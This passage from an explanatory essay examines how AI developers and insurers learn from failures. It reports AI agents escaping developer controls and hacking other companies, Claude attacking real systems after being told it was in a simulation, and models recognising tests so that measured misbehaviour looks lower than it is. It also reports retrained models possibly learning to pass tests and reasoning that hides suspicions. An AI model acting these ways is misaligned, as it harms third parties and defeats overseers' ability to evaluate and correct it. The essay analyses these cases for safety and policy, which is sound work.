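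Within weeks, Anthropic announced improvements to its security, slowed its reinforcement learning and arranged for METR to review the incidents. Amodei writes that the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. This response is an example of failure feedback without a catastrophe. It is too early to say whether the changes were large enough, and none of the four break-ins came to light until months after the January one happened.

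California's 15-day deadline would not have shortened that delay, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. The law probably didn't require a report, since there is no sign that anyone was hurt or that Claude deceived Anthropic to get around its controls.

OpenAI had a more alarming incident that summer. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, describes AI agents that began escaping OpenAI's controls in May and were hacking other companies by July. Yudkowsky and his coauthors complain that OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and that people learned in August it was much worse than the first announcements implied. They are committed critics of AI companies, but the incident also reached the US Senate. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*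 (2026), METR's president told a subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had observed AI systems do.

Some near misses are lapses by the developer and involve no dramatic behaviour by a model. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several from the company's August 2026 report, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in a classifier it had relied on to screen for dangerous requests, and revised one of its estimates of chemical and biological risk for that period.

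A developer can learn a lot from such lapses if it takes them seriously. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s while overconfident operators and regulators discounted the incidents. Kroll and colleagues recommend that organisations examine themselves critically after near misses. They reject the focus on existential risk from future AI, but their advice would be just as useful to people who worry about it.

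### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), Anthropic rated the risk that its models' own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 it had raised its rating for misalignment to "low".

METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), tended to agree with the new rating. Their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also saw examples, withheld from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker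 than the public evidence suggested.

If limited capability is the main protection, developers use it up by making better models. The cast-iron bridge at Norwood Junction similarly lost its safety factor as trains became heavier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that dangerous capabilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, this margin could disappear between one model and the next.

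The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If a method rates the risk "low" 95% of the time when it is low, but also 80% of the time when it is high, then a "low" rating reduces the chance of high risk only to about 17%. The rating may well be correct, but it is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

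METR's review was also limited. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which covered the use of AI to speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, and also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July. Like the 2023 buffer, an early-warning threshold is supposed to lie well short of the danger so that people have time to respond. It can't reliably give them that time if well-informed people disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

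Other researchers can't easily settle the disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly because engineers at other companies could study the details of failures, though competitors might benefit from seeing Anthropic's evidence.

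METR has at least begun to compare developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise, assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If METR repeats the exercise with the same methods, a lesson from one company could help correct the safety margins of the others.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests can replace failures as evidence only if a model behaves in them roughly as it would elsewhere. Models can increasingly detect signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario or an unusually convenient chance to misbehave. METR (2026) raised this as its main disagreement in its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's August report also lists it as a limitation.

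Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 100 situations that it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share q of the tests, the misbehaviour rate that the tests measure is

(1 − q) × 1/100.

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate is 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the true rate. If its successor behaves no better but recognises 99% of them, the measured rate falls to 1 in 10,000. The developer would see a tenfold improvement in safety, although only the ability to spot tests had improved. If the developer followed the correction rule for margins, it would relax its precautions.

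Using several tests doesn't necessarily help, because a model that can detect one test may detect the others for the same reason, just as a single cause can disable both an aircraft system and its backup.

In the July break-ins, Claude attacked real systems after its instructions had told it that it was in a simulation. A model may behave unusually well when it thinks its honesty is being tested, but it may be more willing to attack when it thinks it is in a hacking exercise. Developers therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that a model always behaves worse outside the test.

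They can look for signs of awareness in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This works only while the written reasoning accurately reflects the model's thinking. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave out its suspicions. Mowshowitz's list of lapses includes Anthropic having exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of pressure.

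### Retraining without finding the cause

*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, argues that even when AI developers catch a failure, they may learn less from it than engineers would. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced it to a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, and found that the pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made it worse. Fifteen of the next sixteen missions succeeded. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares write, AI developers respond to bad behaviour by "retraining the AI until the bad behavior is relegated to the fringes". They argue that nobody can properly analyse these failures, because developers don't understand how the models they train work inside.

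Their main example, sycophancy (the tendency of chatbots to flatter people and agree with them), is also one of the better examples against them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another that had limited flattery. Some testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway because its other results looked good. It said it would now treat such behaviour as a possible reason to block a release.

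That is a failure analysis, with a cause and a change in procedure. Anthropic's investigation of the break-ins also went beyond retraining. The company separated the network fault from the model's behaviour and searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar cases.

But neither investigation got as far as NASA could with the wiring. OpenAI found the signal that made its model more sycophantic, but sycophancy was still a problem months later. "Motivated reasoning" describes what Claude did without explaining how its training produced the habit, which Anthropic had known about before the break-ins. Developers do look for causes, contrary to what Yudkowsky and Soares claim, but the two are largely right that developers can't yet trace those causes inside the model.

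Developers don't always need a full explanation of a failure before responding to it. Engineers raised safety factors after collapses they only partly understood, and the extra strength often helped. Retraining a model is riskier because it can change the test results used as evidence along with the behaviour. A model that has stopped misbehaving in tests may have become safer, or it may have learned which behaviour the tests detect. Cotra points out that it is hard to tell which from alignment scores.

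A developer could get better evidence by keeping some tests out of training. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests used for retraining and 10% of the reserved tests. If retraining cuts both rates to 0.1%, the improvement probably extends beyond the tests used for retraining. If the rate falls to 0.1% in those tests but only to 5% in the reserved ones, the model has mostly learned to pass particular tests, and the developer should keep its precautions. The reserved tests have to be realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise them as tests, and the developer has to replace them once it starts using their results to decide how to retrain.

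## AI insurance, where cover is excluded or priced without a loss record

A developer can test its own model before deciding how cautious to be, but an insurer has to price the damage that model might do with few past claims to learn from, and often without seeing the tests. Most insurers have so far either covered AI without charging for it or started to exclude it. A few sell policies priced partly on test results.

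### Silent cover and exclusions

Insurers wrote most business policies without thinking about AI, so the wording neither includes nor excludes it. If a company's chatbot defames somebody, its general liability policy may have to pay. Insurers call this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. These policies in effect carry no loading for AI, because nobody priced the risk.

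Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add three standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest removes general liability cover for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to a firm's products and finished work.

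Insurers don't have to use these exclusions, even after regulators approve them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank study, reports that more than 60 insurers had asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI, and that regulators had approved over 80% of requests. AIG filed an exclusion but said it had no current plans to apply it. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that in September most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

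Some insurers wrote broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley's bars any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose cover because somebody suing it merely mentioned AI. In Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, a researcher warns that even under a narrower exclusion, a builder who used AI for a single estimate might lose cover for a later claim if that estimate contributed to it.

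CSIS also reproduces a table of 14 kinds of AI loss and eight types of policy, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. That count overstates the problem, because if exactly one type of policy covered each kind of loss, 98 combinations would be excluded but every kind of loss would be covered. The table does include some kinds of loss that no policy covers, and those are the real problem.

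An exclusion protects the insurer by leaving the whole risk with the customer, but an insurer that rejects AI claims doesn't find out what they would have cost. Silent cover provides only slightly better feedback, because the insurer pays for AI losses but may never record them as AI losses.

### Policies priced from tests

Munich Re has sold cover for AI performance since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on an error rate, and the policy pays if the AI does worse. Armilla, which sells policies backed by several larger insurers, covers up to $25 million per customer for underperformance, false output and regulatory violations. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, offers up to $50 million. It requires customers to meet its safety standard, and outside evaluators check every quarter that they do. A newer firm, Testudo, covers lawsuits over generative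 AI.

For a narrow task, tests can replace a loss record quite well. If an AI tool makes 100 errors in 10,000 realistic test decisions, its true error rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%, so an insurer could guarantee a rate below 2% without any claims history. The guarantee is safe as long as the customer's real work resembles the test.

Tests give much less information about what an error will cost. CSIS lists AI losses ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada owed after its chatbot invented a refund policy to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. If an insurer had 1,000 claims of $1,000 each and one of $1.5 billion, the average claim would be about $1.5 million, compared with $1,000 without the largest claim. An insurer that hasn't yet seen its largest claim can therefore set the premium far too low.

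The record also goes out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues doubt that past claims will ever be enough, because the length of task that AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a three-year-old claim involves an agent that could handle tasks only about 1/500 as long as today's agents can. They propose starting the price from test results, adjusting it for how and how much a customer uses AI, and adding a charge for losses that could hit many customers at once.

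### One model and a thousand claims

Insurers normally reduce risk by selling many policies, because a loss for one customer usually doesn't mean losses for the others. Selling more policies doesn't reduce risk in this way if one event can cause claims from many customers at once, which insurers call accumulation. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business uses of AI, according to Trout and colleagues, so a fault in one model could affect thousands of customers.

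Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a limit of $1 million and a 1% chance of a full claim each year. The expected annual loss is $10 million. If claims are independent, they will exceed $20 million in fewer than 1 year in 500. Now suppose every customer uses the same model, and the only risk is a 1% chance each year that it fails for all of them. The expected annual loss is still $10 million.

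| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per policy | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Loss in a bad year | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Capital needed beyond the expected loss | $10 million | $990 million |
| Cost of that capital per policy, at 8% a year | $800 | $79,200 |
| Premium before other expenses | $10,800 | $89,200 |

Selling another 1,000 policies helps in the first case, because premiums double while the typical swing in claims grows by only about 40%. In the second case, the worst loss doubles along with premiums. Splitting the original 1,000 policies evenly among three models would cut the loss from any one failure to about $333 million, but the insurer would face such a failure in about 3 years out of 100. The three models might also share a weakness and fail together.

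Accumulation also makes the claims record misleading. In the shared case, the insurer has a 95% chance of going five years without a claim. If it counted those five trials as 5,000 independent policy-years, the rule of three would put the annual risk below 0.06%, about a seventeenth of the true figure.

Even deciding what counts as one claim can be difficult. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers who summarise a report by the Lloyd's Market Association, note that insurers might treat an AI tool's repeated errors as a single claim or as many. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors costing $40,000 each, and the policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit. The insurer pays nothing if each error is a separate claim, but the full $1 million if they are all one claim.

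Trout and colleagues recommend that ordinary policies exclude losses caused by a failure at the model's supplier. Insurers could then price the customers' own mistakes, which are closer to independent of one another. But customers would lose cover for the failures that most of them are least able to control.

### Loading for uncertainty

In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argued that insurers can't properly price the risk of a model that outsiders can't examine. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the broker's head of cyber security, Ed Pocock, said standard AI tests measure what a model can do. But insurers want to know how it fails, how often, and whether it would fail for many customers at once. Developers also train models in ways that raise their scores on published tests, which makes the scores less informative.

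Gallagher Re's main example was Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic at first let only selected partners use it. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," Pocock said. Insurers without access might charge extra for their own uncertainty, raising costs for everyone.

An insurer that can't tell which customers are safer could drive those customers away. Suppose half of its customers have expected AI losses of $2,000 a year and half have $50,000. If it charges everyone the same price, it needs at least $26,000 from each to cover expected losses. The safer customers may refuse to pay 13 times their expected loss, and if they all leave, the price rises to at least $50,000. A good independent test could keep them by showing which customers are safer, so that the insurer can charge them less.

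The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and published its findings, so outsiders had some information. But Global Reinsurance reports that Gallagher Re wants evaluators to measure things like how consistent a model's decisions are and how often it makes things up, under realistic conditions and after each update. Gallagher Re is a broker and would gain from a larger market, but its argument for better access is still convincing. However, "cannot be meaningfully priced" goes too far, because insurers can add a loading for uncertainty, which is a margin for unknown hazards, and they have charged one before with hardly any losses to guide them.

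### Ransomware and cyber insurance

Cyber insurance began in the late 1990s with narrow policies and low limits. For years insurers competed for customers and didn't insist on good security. Then ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, surged in 2020 and 2021. According to the broker Marsh, American cyber insurance prices more than doubled in a year. Insurers also began to require basic protections, such as a second identity check at login. Prices peaked in 2022, and by mid-2024 they had fallen about 15% on Howden's index as security improved and competition returned.

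Failure feedback worked fairly well here. Ransomware losses were frequent and easy to recognise, and insurers survived them. As with reinsurance after Hurricane Andrew, though, a shortage of capital may explain part of the rise in prices.

The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff are much more critical of cyber insurance. According to CSIS, they concluded that cyber insurers mostly competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and arguably financed more ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. An insurer can calibrate its premiums without making its customers much safer.

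Cyber claims also show that a loss record can lag behind a new hazard. Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses So Far* (2026) describes claims at the insurer Resilience up to June 2026. By then, researchers had documented a ransomware attack that an AI agent ran from start to finish, but Resilience treated such attacks as a warning sign rather than a current cause of losses. An insurer that set its loading from those claims alone would have added nothing for attacks run by AI agents.

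### Nuclear premiums and refunds

American insurers had even less evidence to work from when they began covering commercial reactors in 1957. No company would take the risk alone, so insurers formed pools that together offered $60 million of liability cover per plant. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government promised up to $500 million more and limited total liability to $560 million.

The pools had almost no accidents from which to calculate a premium, so they charged a cautious one and put part of it in a reserve. If industry losses stayed low, they returned much of that reserve to reactor owners about ten years later. For example, if an owner paid $100,000, of which $70,000 went into the reserve, and losses used up $10,000 of the reserve, the owner would get $60,000 back and the cover would have cost $40,000.

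This is a clever way to set a margin that nobody can calculate. The insurer can start with a large loading without overcharging its customers forever, and the customers gain if they all avoid accidents. AI insurers could copy it. But a decade without a disaster is weak evidence of how likely a rare one is, and money returned after ten years can't pay for an accident in the fifteenth. The pools also never had to price the worst accident, because their liability was capped at $60 million.

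Trout and colleagues say the nuclear insurers judged the risk remarkably well. By the 1970s the insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, and a later study found this roughly right, unlike the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of once in 20,000. How accurate the insurers were depends on what counts as serious. Their rate is within the range that the first precursor study estimated for core damage at American reactors in the 1970s. Applied worldwide, however, it would imply about 50 severe accidents by now, and there have been three. The insurers were probably about right for incidents well short of a meltdown.

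### Losses too large to teach an insurer anything

Insurers should eventually be able to use claims experience to set reasonable loadings for ordinary AI losses. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect this to happen much as it did for cyber insurance, and CSIS notes that insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies. Insurers will see many disputes over bad advice, false statements and faulty code, and they can adjust their prices each year.

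The same process can't set a loading for catastrophe. An insurer with a $50 million limit pays $50 million whether the harm is $60 million or $60 billion. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, the expected annual payment is $50,000 in both cases, so the premium gives a developer no extra reason to avoid the larger one. Nobody would be left to make a claim after human extinction, so the correct commercial loading for it is zero.

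A loss that insurers barely survive may also end the market rather than correct it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover so abruptly that major building projects stopped and the US government had to intervene. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could provide some cover for AI catastrophes costing less than about $50 billion, but almost none above that.

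AI developers have far less cover than they might need. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, it warned that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

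### Making developers pay for near-catastrophes

Some proposals would give AI developers a financial reason to learn from near misses. Trout and colleagues suggest that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as American reactor owners did. After Three Mile Island, the reactor owners also set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share incident data, and owners of safer plants paid lower premiums. CSIS describes a version for AI in which private insurance covers roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund covers losses into the low tens of billions, and the government backs both.

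Developers who had to pay for each other's accidents would have good reason to inspect each other. But a fund with few members can't spread a large loss widely, and competitors may refuse to share the details that matter most. CSIS adds that officials know where every reactor is and can easily tell when one has had an accident, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses in thousands of businesses at once.

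Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of Trout's coauthors, proposes that courts award punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss, when an AI causes a smaller harm that could easily have been an uninsurable disaster. His reason is that developers expect to pay for accidents after which someone can sue and the company can cover the damages, but not for catastrophes too large for any court to compensate.

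Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, and the developer would never pay most of it. Suppose the release also creates a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident with the same underlying cause. If a court would award $10 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the developer's expected liability before release would rise by $1 billion. The developer would then have a financial reason to prevent the catastrophe before one had ever happened.

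The escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 shows why ordinary damages might not be enough. During a hacking test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the test answers. They touched no customer data, so the provable loss may be small compared with the harm such a model could have done. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the dispute. Under Weil's proposal, a court could also consider how much worse a similar escape might have been.

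The court would need to estimate the chance of catastrophe, however, and nobody has a good record to base an estimate on. If the chance in the example were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $100 million instead of $10 billion, and two reasonable experts could easily disagree by that much. Even a very rough estimate might be better than the present figure, which is usually zero.

American law is another obstacle. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the victim's loss. Courts or legislatures would therefore have to change these rules. Some states also restrict insurance against punitive damages, so an insurer might be unable to include them in a premium.

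Large awards would also give developers a stronger motive to hide near misses, unless the law punished concealment even more heavily. A developer worth less than the award would go bankrupt, so it would ignore the part it couldn't pay, much as it now ignores the largest catastrophes. And the threat of large awards would help prevent catastrophes only if smaller accidents had the same causes. If an AI behaved well until it could take over, there might be no earlier victim who could sue.
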